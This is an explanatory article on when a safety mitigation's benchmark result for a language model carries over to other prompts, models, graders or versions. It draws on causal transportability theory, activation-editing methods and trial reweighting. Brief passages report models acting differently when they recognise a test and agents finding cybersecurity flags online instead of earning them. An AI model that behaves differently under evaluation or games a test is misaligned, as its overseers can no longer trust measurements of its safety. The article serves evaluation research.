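# When a Safety Mitigation Tested on One Benchmark Can Be Trusted Elsewhere

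## What does a benchmark result say about a safety mitigation?

A safety mitigation is a change to a language model, or to the instructions and software around it, meant to reduce a harmful behaviour. Developers usually test a mitigation on one set of prompts, with one or a few models and one scoring method, then rely on it under other conditions. The benefit may not carry over. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job candidates under written instructions not to discriminate. In simple test prompts, the instructions almost eliminated differences in interview rates by race and gender. When the researchers added realistic details such as the company's name and culture, differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared under the same instructions.

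The instructions did work in the simple prompts. Trouble starts when someone reads that result as a property of the instructions, good anywhere.

### Benchmarks, graders and effects

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring a model's responses. The grader applies that rule. It can be a person or a program that searches each response for a refusal phrase, but evaluators often use a second language model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this use of a model "LLM-as-a-judge" and recommends checking such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. A model's responses to the same prompt also vary from run to run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls each attempt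 a trial and runs several to get steadier results.

The effect of a mitigation is the difference in the rate of a behaviour with and without it, on the same prompts. Suppose a benchmark holds 200 requests for dangerous help, and the model complies with 60 of them (30%) without the mitigation and 20 (10%) with it. The effect is a reduction of 20 percentage points. A reader can't judge the mitigation from the 10% alone, since some models comply with 10% of such requests without any mitigation. The size of the possible reduction also depends on the prompts. If the model complies with only 4% of a different set without the mitigation, no mitigation could reduce that rate by 20 points.

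Causal theory has a notation for this comparison. In the expression $P(y \mid do(a))$, $y$ is an outcome, such as a harmful answer, and $a$ is a setting of the mitigation, on or off. The whole expression is the probability of outcome $y$ when someone sets the mitigation to $a$ for every prompt, regardless of what would otherwise have decided the setting. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define the "do" as an operation on a model of how variables determine one another: delete the equation that normally determines $a$, put a constant in its place, and leave every other equation alone. With 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the effect is

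$$P(y \mid do(a=1)) - P(y \mid do(a=0)).$$

The expression $P(y \mid a)$, without the "do", is the rate of the outcome among cases where the mitigation was on, and it can be misleading about whether the mitigation helps or harms. Suppose a company runs a content filter only on accounts that have drawn complaints, which make up a tenth of its traffic. Its logs show harmful answers in 4% of the filtered conversations and 1% of the unfiltered ones, so the filter appears to raise the rate by three percentage points. But people with flagged accounts ask for worse things. If the filter stops two of every three harmful answers, then filtering everyone would give a rate of 0.7% and filtering no one a rate of 2.1%, a reduction of 1.4 points. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software that sends harder questions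 to a larger model, which can then look worse in the logs merely because it got the harder questions.

A benchmark can run each prompt through the same model with the mitigation on and then off. In Frauen and colleagues' notation, $Y(a)$ is the outcome that would follow if the system were set to $a$, and the quantity of interest is the average of $Y(1) - Y(0)$. A doctor can never observe both outcomes for one patient at one time, because the patient either took the drug or did not. An evaluator of a language model can come very close, because only the randomness of the model's sampling differs between the two runs. In this respect, a benchmark isolates the effect of an intervention better than most clinical trials do.

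### Four things that one score fixes

Even a clean comparison on a benchmark holds only for the prompts, model, grader and exact version of the mitigation used in the test.

The wording, length, language and format of the prompts may each affect the result. Choosing them is part of what the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls the evaluation protocol, the full set of procedures in an evaluation, from choosing items to scoring outputs.

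Models served under the same name can differ. A provider may serve a compressed copy, change a configuration without notice, or introduce a bug in the software that runs the model. According to the network's guide, all of these can alter behaviour in ways that do not show up in total scores.

A benchmark result can reflect the grader's biases. Frauen and colleagues consider a case where a language-model judge systematically favours long responses and there are no unbiased human labels to compare it against. Grading more examples with that judge would narrow the error bars without correcting the bias. If a mitigation made answers longer, the judge would give it a higher score, even though users may notice no benefit.

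A benchmark tests one specific version of a mitigation. An anti-bias instruction is a particular paragraph of text, a filter has a threshold above which it blocks, and an edit to a model's internals has a strength and a location. An engineer who shortens the instruction or lowers the threshold has made a new mitigation that nobody has tested yet.

Changing any of the four gives a new question, with its own $P(y \mid do(a))$ and possibly a different answer. The same is true of experiments outside AI. In their 1963 text on experiments, which Pearl and Bareinboim quote, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley asked to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises. Here, the prompts correspond to the population and the grader to the measurement, while the model is closest to a setting. The conditions of the test are the source, and the conditions in which someone wants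 to rely on the mitigation are the target. To transport an effect is to infer it in the target from results in the source, under stated assumptions.

The four also limit what a reader can conclude from comparing two published numbers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to get a harmful response from a system succeed. They argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on low-validity measurements or on comparisons between rates that aren't comparable. If one company's system has a rate of 5% and another's has 20%, a reader can't tell from those numbers alone whether the first system has better safeguards, was tested with milder prompts, or was scored by a grader with a narrower definition of harm.

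### Internal and external validity

Researchers who run experiments ask separately whether an effect was real in the test and whether it holds elsewhere. A test of a mitigation has internal validity if the mitigation caused the measured difference. External validity is whether a causal relationship holds over variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes, a definition that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes from the methodologists William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. Those guidelines cover trials with human participants, but their recommendation to treat a single study as informative about one specific configuration suits benchmarks just as well.

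Either kind of validity can fail without the other. In the hiring case, only external validity failed. The instructions reduced bias in the simple prompts but not in prompts with company details. With the filter on flagged accounts, only internal validity failed. Its logs come from the users, prompts and model that the company cares about, so the test matches deployment. The problem is a bad comparison, which more realistic data would not fix.

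Both kinds of failure have been documented for capability scores, which measure how well a model does a task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from the records of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Some agents in cybersecurity tests were supposed to obtain secret strings by hacking but found them in blog posts online, so their scores overstated their skill even within the test. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests would not have satisfied the maintainers of the code. Those passes were genuine, but they overstated how useful the work would be to a real project. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that which kind of failure a problem is depends on what the evaluator claims. A tight limit on an agent's computing budget undermines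 the internal validity of a test of general hacking ability. If the claim concerns only that agent under that budget, the limit matters only when someone extends the result to other budgets.

Unlike a drug, a language model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, which threatens external validity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that such cues are unlikely to occur in real use, and that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so. A mitigation's measured effect could be too small if the untreated model already behaves well because the prompts look like a test, since this leaves little harm to reduce. The effect could be too large if the mitigation is itself text that makes the prompt look more like a test.

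The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. According to the European Commission, the chapter containing this requirement applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

### Mitigations that work inside the model

Some mitigations operate on a model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes text, rather than on the text itself, as instructions and filters do. A language model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, typically thousands of numbers long, which the next layer takes as input. One such list, written $h$ below, can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

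Activations are useful for safety because many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space. The standard way to find one of these directions, as Karvonen and Marks describe it, is to run the model on two contrasting groups of texts, such as honest and dishonest statements, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction along which the two groups differ.

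A **probe** is a small classifier that reads an activation $h$ without changing it and returns a score, often a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. Its developer trains the weights on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. To turn the probe into a mitigation, the developer also has to choose a threshold and an action. For example, when the score for "harmful request" passes the threshold, the system might withhold the answer or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

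**Steering vectors** push. The developer takes a direction $v$ and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. When the direction is computed from honest and dishonest statements, a positive $\alpha$ is meant to make the model's answers more honest. The push is the same size for every text, including those where the model would have been honest without it.

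**Concept editing** removes or resets the part of the activations that carries a concept. Let $u$ be the concept's direction, scaled to length one, and let $\langle h,u\rangle$ be the position of $h$ along that direction. The edit is

$$h' = h - (\langle h,u\rangle - b)\,u,$$

which moves the position to a chosen value $b$ and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ as it was. Suppose that texts about one group of job candidates average 6 along the direction for race and texts about another group average 2. Setting $b$ to the midpoint, 4, gives a candidate at 5.5 and a candidate at 2.5 the same position, so a later layer that reads this direction can no longer tell them apart. Karvonen and Marks used an edit of this type against hiring bias.

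The choice of $b$ can affect whether the model still works. Setting $b$ to zero erases the component, but in the example neither group normally has a value of zero, so later layers may handle it badly. In preliminary trials with the Gemma-3 models, Karvonen and Marks found that setting the component to zero could leave a model unable to give valid answers. A benchmark that counts only harmful answers would give such a model a perfect score.

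A **sparse autoencoder** is a separate network that rewrites each of a model's activations as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands, each with its own direction, and rebuilds the activation from that sum. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and the use of many features at once. People can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is active. A developer who finds a feature that is active on requests for malicious software could set it to zero, rebuild the activation without it and let the model continue from there. The rebuilding is never exact, so inserting the autoencoder changes the model's behaviour a little even when the developer alters no feature. A careful test has to separate that change from the effect of the edit.

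### Why internal mitigations looked more portable

Real hiring combines job descriptions, employers, candidates and instructions in more ways than anyone can test, and an instruction not to use demographic information has to work in each combination. Karvonen and Marks compare giving a model that instruction with editing it internally so that it can't represent demographic information. They expected the edit to hold up better, because earlier research had found that internal representations typically generalise across many scenarios and prompts. If the model represents race along the same direction whichever company is hiring, an edit worked out on simple prompts should also work on complicated ones.

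The argument applies to cases that instructions and anonymised résumés handle poorly. For instance, a model can infer race from a candidate's college even if the résumé never mentions race, and deleting names does not prevent this. Editing the model's activations might, if race inferred from a college lies along the same direction as race signalled by a name.

Editing a model's activations requires access to them, which a business that rents a commercial model over the internet usually lacks. A more serious problem is that anyone who expects an edit to carry over is assuming that the concept keeps its direction in the new prompts and that the model's decision still depends on the concept through that direction. These are assumptions about how a particular model works, and they can be false. Karvonen and Marks themselves cite an experiment by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan in which an edit against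 racial bias generalised poorly across prompt templates. Pearl and Bareinboim think researchers tend to leave such assumptions unstated because an explicit assumption invites criticism. They propose using a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes marking the mechanisms that may differ between source and target.

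## When does causal theory allow a result to be carried to a new setting?

To use Pearl and Bareinboim's theory, an analyst supplies experimental results from the source and a diagram showing where the target may differ. The theory then gives either a formula for the effect in the target or a proof that no formula exists. The calculations are fairly routine, but the analyst can go wrong in drawing the diagram, because the data may not be able to confirm its assumptions.

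### Drawing the differences

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For a drug trial, arrows might run from the drug and from age to illness. Each variable has its own equation, so illness is some function of the drug, age and unmeasured background factors, but the analyst doesn't need to know that function. A dashed double-headed arrow joins two variables that are influenced by the same unmeasured factor. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect of one variable on the other.

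To compare two settings, Pearl and Bareinboim start with a graph that holds in both. For each variable whose equation or distribution of background factors might differ between the settings, the analyst adds a selection node, written $S$, with an arrow to that variable. The graph with its selection nodes is called the selection diagram. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) explains that a selection node is an indicator that points to a part of the process that may differ between the populations. The node isn't a quantity that anyone could measure.

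Leaving out a selection node is an assumption too. An analyst who puts none on illness assumes that people of the same age who get the same treatment fall ill at the same rate in both places. Putting a selection node on every variable would mean that the analyst has no reason to think the two settings work alike in any respect, and the source experiment would then be useless.

The quantity of interest is $P^*(y \mid do(a))$, where the asterisk marks the target and $a$ can now be the setting of any treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim call it transportable if the diagram, experiments in the source, and passive observations in both the source and the target together determine a single value for it. This means that any two sets of equations that fit the diagram and produce the same data also give the same effect in the target. The definition allows no experiments in the target because anyone who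 could run a full one there would not need to transport a result.

The simplest way to establish transportability is to find measured variables that screen off the selection nodes from the outcome. The analyst deletes every arrow into the treatment, because an experimenter now sets it, and traces each path from a selection node to the outcome, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a variable fixed normally blocks the paths that run through it. The exception is a variable that two arrows on the path both point into, which blocks the path until it is held fixed. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once someone reveals that at least one came up tails, a head on one means a tail on the other. If holding the treatment and a set of variables $Z$ fixed blocks every path, Pearl and Bareinboim call $Z$ S-admissible. For each value of $Z$, the outcome then responds to the treatment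 the same way in both settings.

A selection node that points only at the treatment therefore doesn't prevent a result from being carried to a new setting. Two companies may switch on a content filter for different kinds of account, but this doesn't affect what the filter would do if each company switched it on for everyone.

### Three cases, three formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim's running example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treatment reduces the risk of an illness by 2 percentage points in younger people and 10 points in older people. If half of the people in Los Angeles are older, the average reduction there is 6 points.

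In the simplest case, the cities differ only in age. The selection node points at age, and holding age fixed blocks its path to illness. The derivation starts by splitting the target effect by age, $z$:

$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(a), z)\,P^*(z \mid do(a)).$$

Because age is S-admissible, the age-specific results from Los Angeles can stand in for those of New York. And because a treatment can't change anyone's age, $P^*(z \mid do(a))$ is simply the age distribution of New York. This gives

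$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(a), z)\,P^*(z).$$

If 75% of New Yorkers are older, the reduction there is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 points. Demographers have made this kind of correction, called standardisation, for over a century. The diagram adds the condition under which the correction is right.

Now suppose nobody recorded age, but the trial recorded language proficiency, which has no effect on the treatment or the illness but tends to rise with age. In Los Angeles, 20% of younger people and 80% of older people are proficient. The treatment therefore seems to work better on proficient people (8.4 points) than on the rest (3.6 points), only because more of them are older. In New York, 65% of people are proficient, compared with 50% in Los Angeles. Reweighting by proficiency would give 0.65 × 8.4 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 6.7 points.

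That answer is wrong if New Yorkers are no older and simply learn the language earlier, so that half of the younger ones are proficient. The reduction is then still 6 points, and the correct formula makes no adjustment at all:

$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = P(y \mid do(a)).$$

In the diagram, the only path from the selection node $S$ to illness is $S \to \text{proficiency} \leftarrow \text{age} \to \text{illness}$. Because two arrows meet at proficiency, the path is blocked unless an analyst holds proficiency fixed. Reweighting by proficiency holds it fixed and therefore opens the path.

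The figure of 6.7 is also wrong under a different explanation of the same data. If 75% of New Yorkers are older, and proficiency depends on age just as it does in Los Angeles, then 65% are again proficient, but the true reduction is 8 points. The selection node points at age, which nobody measured, and holding proficiency fixed doesn't block the path from that node through age to illness. An analyst can't tell from the proficiency rates which explanation is right. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion rather than a statistical one.

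The variable that differs may also lie between the treatment and the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a drug that affects heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol. Once researchers announce that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell other products that lower it, and people's cholesterol no longer responds to the drug as it did in the trial. Here the source and target are the same place at different times. The selection node points at cholesterol, $z$, and the formula is

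$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(a), z)\,P^*(z \mid a).$$

The derivation again splits the target effect by $z$, but the drug changes cholesterol, so $P^*(z \mid do(a))$ no longer reduces to $P^*(z)$. If no hidden factor influences both cholesterol and the decision to take the drug, people who choose the drug have the same cholesterol levels as people assigned to it. Then $P^*(z \mid do(a))$ equals $P^*(z \mid a)$, which researchers can estimate without an experiment. The other term comes from the trial, since holding cholesterol and the drug fixed blocks the selection node's path to heart disease. Suppose heart disease develops in 5% of treated patients with low cholesterol and 15% of those with high cholesterol. If 80% of treated patients reach low cholesterol in the trial but only 40% do in the target, the disease develops in 7% of treated patients in the trial and 11% in the target.

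Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, compares the three formulas and points out that each determines what an investigator must take from the experiment, what from observation, and how to combine them. The cholesterol formula has rarely been used in practice. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, knew of no published example that made a convincing case that an effect could be transported only by adjusting for something the treatment had changed.

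### When no formula exists

For larger diagrams, which may have several selection nodes and many hidden causes, an analyst can use the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995. Depending on which paths the graph blocks, the rules allow the analyst to drop an observation, exchange an action for an observation, or drop an action. The analyst starts with $P(y \mid do(a), s)$, where $s$ marks the target, and rewrites it until no term contains both a "do" and an $s$. Terms without an $s$ are estimated from the source, and terms without a "do" are estimated from passive observation of the target.

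If an analyst fails to find such a rewriting, there may be none, or the analyst may have missed it. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, gave an algorithm that returns a correct formula whenever one exists. They also proved that whenever it fails, the diagram contains an s-hedge, a cluster of variables linked by hidden common causes with a selection node pointing into it, and that no formula exists for such a diagram. This completeness result holds for a given diagram when the analyst assumes nothing about the form of the equations. An analyst who assumes more, for instance that the effects of two causes add up, can sometimes find a formula where the algorithm finds none.

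The smallest diagram without a formula has a treatment $A$ that affects an outcome $Y$, a hidden factor $U$ that affects both, and a selection node pointing at $Y$. Bareinboim and Pearl's proof uses two sets of equations that fit this diagram. Every variable is 0 or 1, $U$ is a fair coin toss, and without intervention, people take the treatment exactly when $U = 1$.

In the source, both sets of equations make $Y = 1$ exactly when $A$ and $U$ differ, so all source data, including experimental data, are the same under either set. In the target, the first set makes $Y = 1$ exactly when $A$ and $U$ match, while the second makes $Y = 1$ for everyone. $A$ and $U$ always match for people in the target who choose their own treatment, so someone who only observes them sees $Y = 1$ every time under either set. If an experimenter gave the treatment to everyone in the target, $Y$ would be 1 for half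 of them under the first set and for all of them under the second.

A larger sample wouldn't help, because the observer never sees the combinations of $A$ and $U$ on which the two sets differ. An analyst would need an experiment in the target setting or a further assumption to calculate the effect, but can sometimes put bounds on it even when no formula gives its exact value.

### A diagram for a mitigation

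Pearl and Bareinboim's examples are about people. The following diagram, which is original here, applies their theory to a mitigation that edits a model's activations:

$$X \to H \to R \to Y, \qquad A \to H, \qquad X \to Y.$$

$X$ stands for the features of the prompt, such as its length, language and amount of background detail. $A$ is whether the mitigation is on or off, $H$ is the activations, $R$ is the response and $Y$ is the grade. An arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$ because a grader usually reads the prompt along with the response. For a filter that withholds answers, the arrow from $A$ would go to $R$ instead of to $H$. No arrow points into $A$ because the evaluator sets it.

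The nearest published diagram is in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which studies judges rather than mitigations. The diagram connects a prompt, a response, the score from a cheap language-model judge and a more trusted label. Dashed arrows show that the relation between score and label may change.

An evaluator who runs the same model with the same software in the source and the target knows that the steps from prompt to activations and from activations to response are the same in both. Leaving out the selection nodes for these two steps therefore requires almost no assumption. Analysts of medical trials, by contrast, have to assume that bodies in two cities respond alike. For the evaluator, how much of a benchmark result carries over depends on which of the other parts have changed.

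**If only the prompts differ, reweight.** The selection node points at $X$, and the case has the same form as the one with age. Applying the age formula with the mitigation on and off, and subtracting, gives

$$\Delta^* = \sum_x \Delta(x)\,P^*(x),$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the effect measured on prompts of type $x$ and $P^*(x)$ is the share of that type in the target.

Take a mitigation that changes the rate of harmful answers by −20 points on bare prompts and by −4 points on prompts rich in context. On a benchmark with 90% bare prompts, its effect is

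$$0.9 \times (-20) + 0.1 \times (-4) = -18.4 \text{ points}.$$

Real users write longer prompts, and only 30% of those in the target are bare. There the developer should expect

$$0.3 \times (-20) + 0.7 \times (-4) = -8.8 \text{ points}.$$

The mitigation works as well as before on each type of prompt, yet less than half of the average benefit remains. The developer could have predicted this without running any prompts from the target, but only with separate results for each type, because a published average of −18.4 can't be reweighted. The corrected figure is also less precise than the original. On a benchmark of 200 prompts, only 20 would be rich in context, and those 20 now receive 70% of the weight. Statisticians face the same problem when they use weighting to apply trial results to new populations.

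Reweighting works only if the benchmark includes some prompts of every type found in the target. If the benchmark has no context-rich prompts, the formula contains an effect that nobody measured. For instance, reweighting Karvonen and Marks's results on simple prompts could not have revealed the bias that appeared when they added company details.

It also needs types that capture every relevant difference. Suppose the −4 for context-rich prompts is an average of −7 for moderately long prompts and −1 for very long ones, which the benchmark contains in equal numbers. If all the context-rich prompts in the target are very long, the effect there is −6.7 points, not −8.8. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) traces errors like this to two factors: how strongly the overlooked feature changes the effect, and how differently it is distributed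 in the two settings after accounting for the recorded features. The error disappears if either factor is zero.

Counting features can mislead in the same way. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, give an example in which a label depends on many yes-or-no features, some more important than others, and the two settings differ only in how common the features are. A prediction based on all the features carries over, but one based only on how many are present does not, because a count of one may refer to an important feature in the source and a trivial one in the target. An evaluator who sorted prompts only by how many details they contain would run the same risk.

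**If only the grader differs, rescore.** The selection node points at $Y$. The model would have produced the same responses whoever graded them, so the stored responses remain valid evidence of what the mitigation does. Only the step from response to grade is new:

$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_{x,r} P^*(y \mid x, r)\,P(x, r \mid do(a)).$$

The evaluator runs the new grader on the stored responses produced with and without the mitigation, then subtracts one rate from the other. This is impossible if the developer kept only the scores. The formula also assumes that the grader has no influence on the response. A human tester who both asks follow-up questions and scores the conversation influences the responses, so replacing the tester requires new conversations.

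When the new grader is expensive, an evaluator may prefer to grade a small sample with it and use those grades to convert the old scores. Landesberg and Narayan tested such conversions with GPT-5 as the trusted grader. A conversion fitted to one system's responses also worked for three others but failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, though all of them answered the same prompts. Because a mitigation also alters responses, an evaluator who fits a conversion with the mitigation off should check it again with the mitigation on.

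**If the model differs, the mitigation needs a new test.** Selection nodes now point at both $H$ and $R$. The new model computes different activations from the same prompt and turns them into responses differently, so the mechanism between the mitigation and the response has changed. Nobody has yet run the mitigation on this model, so the target data include no responses with the mitigation on. The diagram is therefore consistent with almost any effect. If the new model gives harmful answers to 12% of prompts without the mitigation, the mitigation could lower that rate to 0% or raise it to 100%.

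To use the cholesterol formula with activations in place of cholesterol, an evaluator would measure how the mitigation changes the new model's activations and then apply the old model's relation between activations and responses. But that relation would have to be the same in both models, and the activations of two different models usually have no common coordinates. An evaluator who can run the new model with the mitigation on can also collect its responses directly, without the formula. A new model therefore generally requires new experiments, but the evaluator can reuse the prompts and the grader instead of building a new benchmark.

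Changing the mitigation also requires new experiments, since the source contains no results for the new value of $A$. When several things change at once, the evaluator combines the remedies. If the prompts and the grader are both new, for example, the evaluator rescores the stored responses separately for each type of prompt and then reweights the results. If the model also changes, the stored responses are not enough.

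### Who checks the diagram?

The main objection to the theory is that its answer depends on a diagram nobody can fully check. The algorithm's completeness doesn't solve this, because the algorithm takes the diagram as given. If the analyst has left out a selection node, it will return a precise formula for the wrong situation. The language-proficiency case shows that data can fit two diagrams equally well even though the correct answer differs between them.

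Huitfeldt and colleagues add that the method is valid only if the analyst accounts for every cause of the outcome that differs between the settings, including causes that don't alter the size of the effect. They imagine a trial that finds homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If unmeasured causes of heart disease differ in another population, an analyst who follows the diagram can't predict homeopathy's effect there, even though that difference is no reason to expect it to work. The same problem could arise with a mitigation if requests in the target setting were more dangerous in some unrecorded way that raised the rate of harmful answers by the same amount with and without the mitigation. The effect would carry over, but the diagram alone wouldn't justify that conclusion.

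Pearl and Bareinboim accept this second point. They describe their results as a worst-case analysis, in which any variable might alter the effect, and note that analysts who can rule out some of these interactions may be able to carry more results to new settings.

The main objection is that an analyst needs enough background knowledge to say where two populations may differ, and this knowledge may be only partly available. They concede this, but reply that any causal conclusion drawn without an experiment requires similar knowledge, and that it is better to make the assumptions explicit. The diagram shows what an analyst must know for the inference to succeed and how far the conclusion depends on things nobody knows. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, add that people can judge the scientific plausibility of such assumptions or test them statistically.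 Many statisticians instead assume directly that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, outcomes don't depend on the setting. Pearl (2015), in *Generalizing Experimental Findings*, argues that assumptions of this type must be combined with structural ones to cover all the conditions that permit generalisation.

This reply makes the disagreement more specific, though it doesn't correct a wrong diagram. A developer who relies on the figure of −8.8 assumes that the model is unchanged and that the division into bare and context-rich prompts captures everything relevant. A critic can then name a feature that the division leaves out, such as language, and ask for results broken down by that feature.

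How plausible the assumptions are depends a good deal on where the benchmark came from. Huitfeldt and colleagues allow that the method can be reasonable when investigators drew their sample from a known population by a rule they fully understand. Benchmark builders meet that condition if, for example, they took prompts from a log of real conversations and deliberately overrepresented bare ones, because they know the rule and can correct for it by reweighting. But prompts that researchers wrote by hand may differ from real ones in ways that nobody has listed.

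Evaluators of language models can also experiment in the target setting, an option that Pearl and Bareinboim's definition excludes. A developer could run the model on a hundred context-rich prompts from real use, with the mitigation on and off, and see whether the effect is near −4 points. Some interpretability researchers propose going further by combining transportability theory with direct study of the network's mechanism. Evaluators have to rely most on the diagram when they can't test the mitigation in the target, for example because the conversations are private, the prompts don't exist yet, or they have no access to the model.

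## What have clinical and social trials shown about carrying results over?

Medical and social researchers often need to apply a trial's results to people who were not in it. Most assume that a short list of conditions holds, then use the trial's data to estimate the effect in the target population. In a few cases, someone had also run a trial in the target population, so researchers could compare the estimate with that trial's result.

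### Which conditions can data confirm?

Shi, Pan and Miao (2022), in *Data integration in causal inference*, set out the usual conditions for carrying results over. The treatment must be well defined, without several versions under one name. One unit's treatment must not affect another unit's outcome (no interference). Units with the same measured features must have comparable outcomes in the source and the target. Every kind of unit found in the target must also occur in the source (overlap). These conditions presuppose that the trial is internally valid.

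*Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that both settings must measure outcomes the same way, which for a benchmark means using the same grader.

An evaluator can usually tell from records whether the treatment is well defined. For a mitigation, this means checking that the source and the target use the same text, threshold and software. Interference, where treating one subject affects another's outcome, depends on how the treatment works and how researchers set up the test. It can occur in a vaccine trial because vaccinated people protect their neighbours. A benchmark that starts a fresh conversation for each prompt avoids interference, but it may occur when agents share files or an assistant remembers earlier conversations.

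Analysts can check for overlap in the data, at least for recorded features. Shi and colleagues give the example of a trial that could not recruit anyone from a certain area. Its result carries over to that area only if location makes no difference after accounting for the other features.

Source data can't show that outcomes are comparable, because that depends on results in the target that nobody has observed. Outcomes from the target can refute comparability, but a match doesn't prove it, since two errors may cancel out. A weaker condition is often enough when the analyst wants only the difference that the treatment makes. Only that difference then has to be the same in the source and target for units with the same features. This condition would cover Huitfeldt and colleagues' homeopathy example, where only the rate of illness differs.

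Recording more features makes it more plausible that similar units respond alike, but it also divides the data more finely, which makes overlap less likely. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 types of prompt, and many benchmarks have fewer prompts than that.

### Three ways to estimate the target effect

An evaluator can apply the reweighting formula by hand when there are two types of prompt, but needs a statistical model when prompts differ in many features, some of them continuous. Statisticians disagree about what to model.

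Suppose a mitigation lowers the rate of harmful answers by 20 points on short prompts and 4 points on long ones. The benchmark has 950 short prompts and 50 long ones, so the average reduction is 19.2 points. In the target setting, half of the prompts are long, so the average reduction is 12 points.

In one approach, the analyst uses the source data to fit a model that predicts a unit's outcome from its features, with and without the treatment, then averages the predicted differences over the units in the target. The model has to be right, even for kinds of unit that are rare in the source. A model that ignored prompt length would predict a difference of −19.2 for every prompt, and so for the target as a whole.

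Another approach is to leave the outcomes alone and reweight the units. Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Transportability of Trial Results Using Inverse Odds of Sampling Weights*, derive weights for this purpose. The analyst puts the source units and a sample of target units in one table and estimates $q(x)$, the probability that a unit with features $x$ came from the source. Each source unit then gets the weight

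$$w(x) = \frac{1-q(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is the inverse of the odds that such a unit came from the source. Suppose the evaluator adds 1,000 prompts from the target, 500 short and 500 long. Of the 1,450 short prompts in the table, 950 came from the benchmark, so each of those gets a weight of 500/950, or about 0.53. Of the 550 long prompts, 50 came from the benchmark, and each of those gets a weight of 10. Short and long prompts now count equally, and the weighted average is −12. No outcome model is necessary, but $q(x)$ has to be right.

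A doubly robust estimator uses both models. In its simplest form, it averages the outcome model's predictions over the target and then adds a correction, the weighted average of the model's errors in the source:

$$\hat\Delta^* = \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in \text{target}} \hat\Delta(x_j)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{source}} w(x_i)\,\big(d_i - \hat\Delta(x_i)\big)}{\sum_{i \in \text{source}} w(x_i)}}_{\text{correction}}.$$

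Here $m$ is the number of target units, $\hat\Delta(x)$ is the predicted effect for features $x$, and $d_i$ is the measured difference in source unit $i$'s outcome with and without the mitigation. Medical trials can't measure that difference for a single patient, so analysts apply the same idea to each treatment group separately.

The outcome model that ignores length predicts an effect of −19.2 for both short and long prompts. The measured effects are −20 on short prompts and −4 on long ones, so the errors (measured minus predicted) are −0.8 and +15.2. With the right weights, the average error is 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 15.2 = 7.2, and adding it to the prediction gives −12. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average about zero under any weights, so the estimate is again about −12. If both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong too.

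None of these methods needs outcomes from the target, but they do need data on the characteristics of its units, which can be a problem when the records are private. Adamson and colleagues describe methods that choose the weights so that averages in the source match published summaries of the target. A company could apply the same idea to a mitigation by publishing the average length and language mix of its users' prompts, without releasing any conversations.

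### What reweighting costs

Statisticians express the precision lost to reweighting as an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to about 263 for the short prompts and 5,000 for the long ones, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 5,263, or about 190. If results vary about equally within each type of prompt, the 1,000 weighted prompts give as much information as 190 equally weighted ones. For a behaviour that occurs 30% of the time, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to 6.5.

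Adding more short prompts would hardly help, because the 50 long ones carry half the weight in the average. Even with a million short prompts, the effective sample size would stay below 200. Adding 50 long prompts instead would raise it to about 360.

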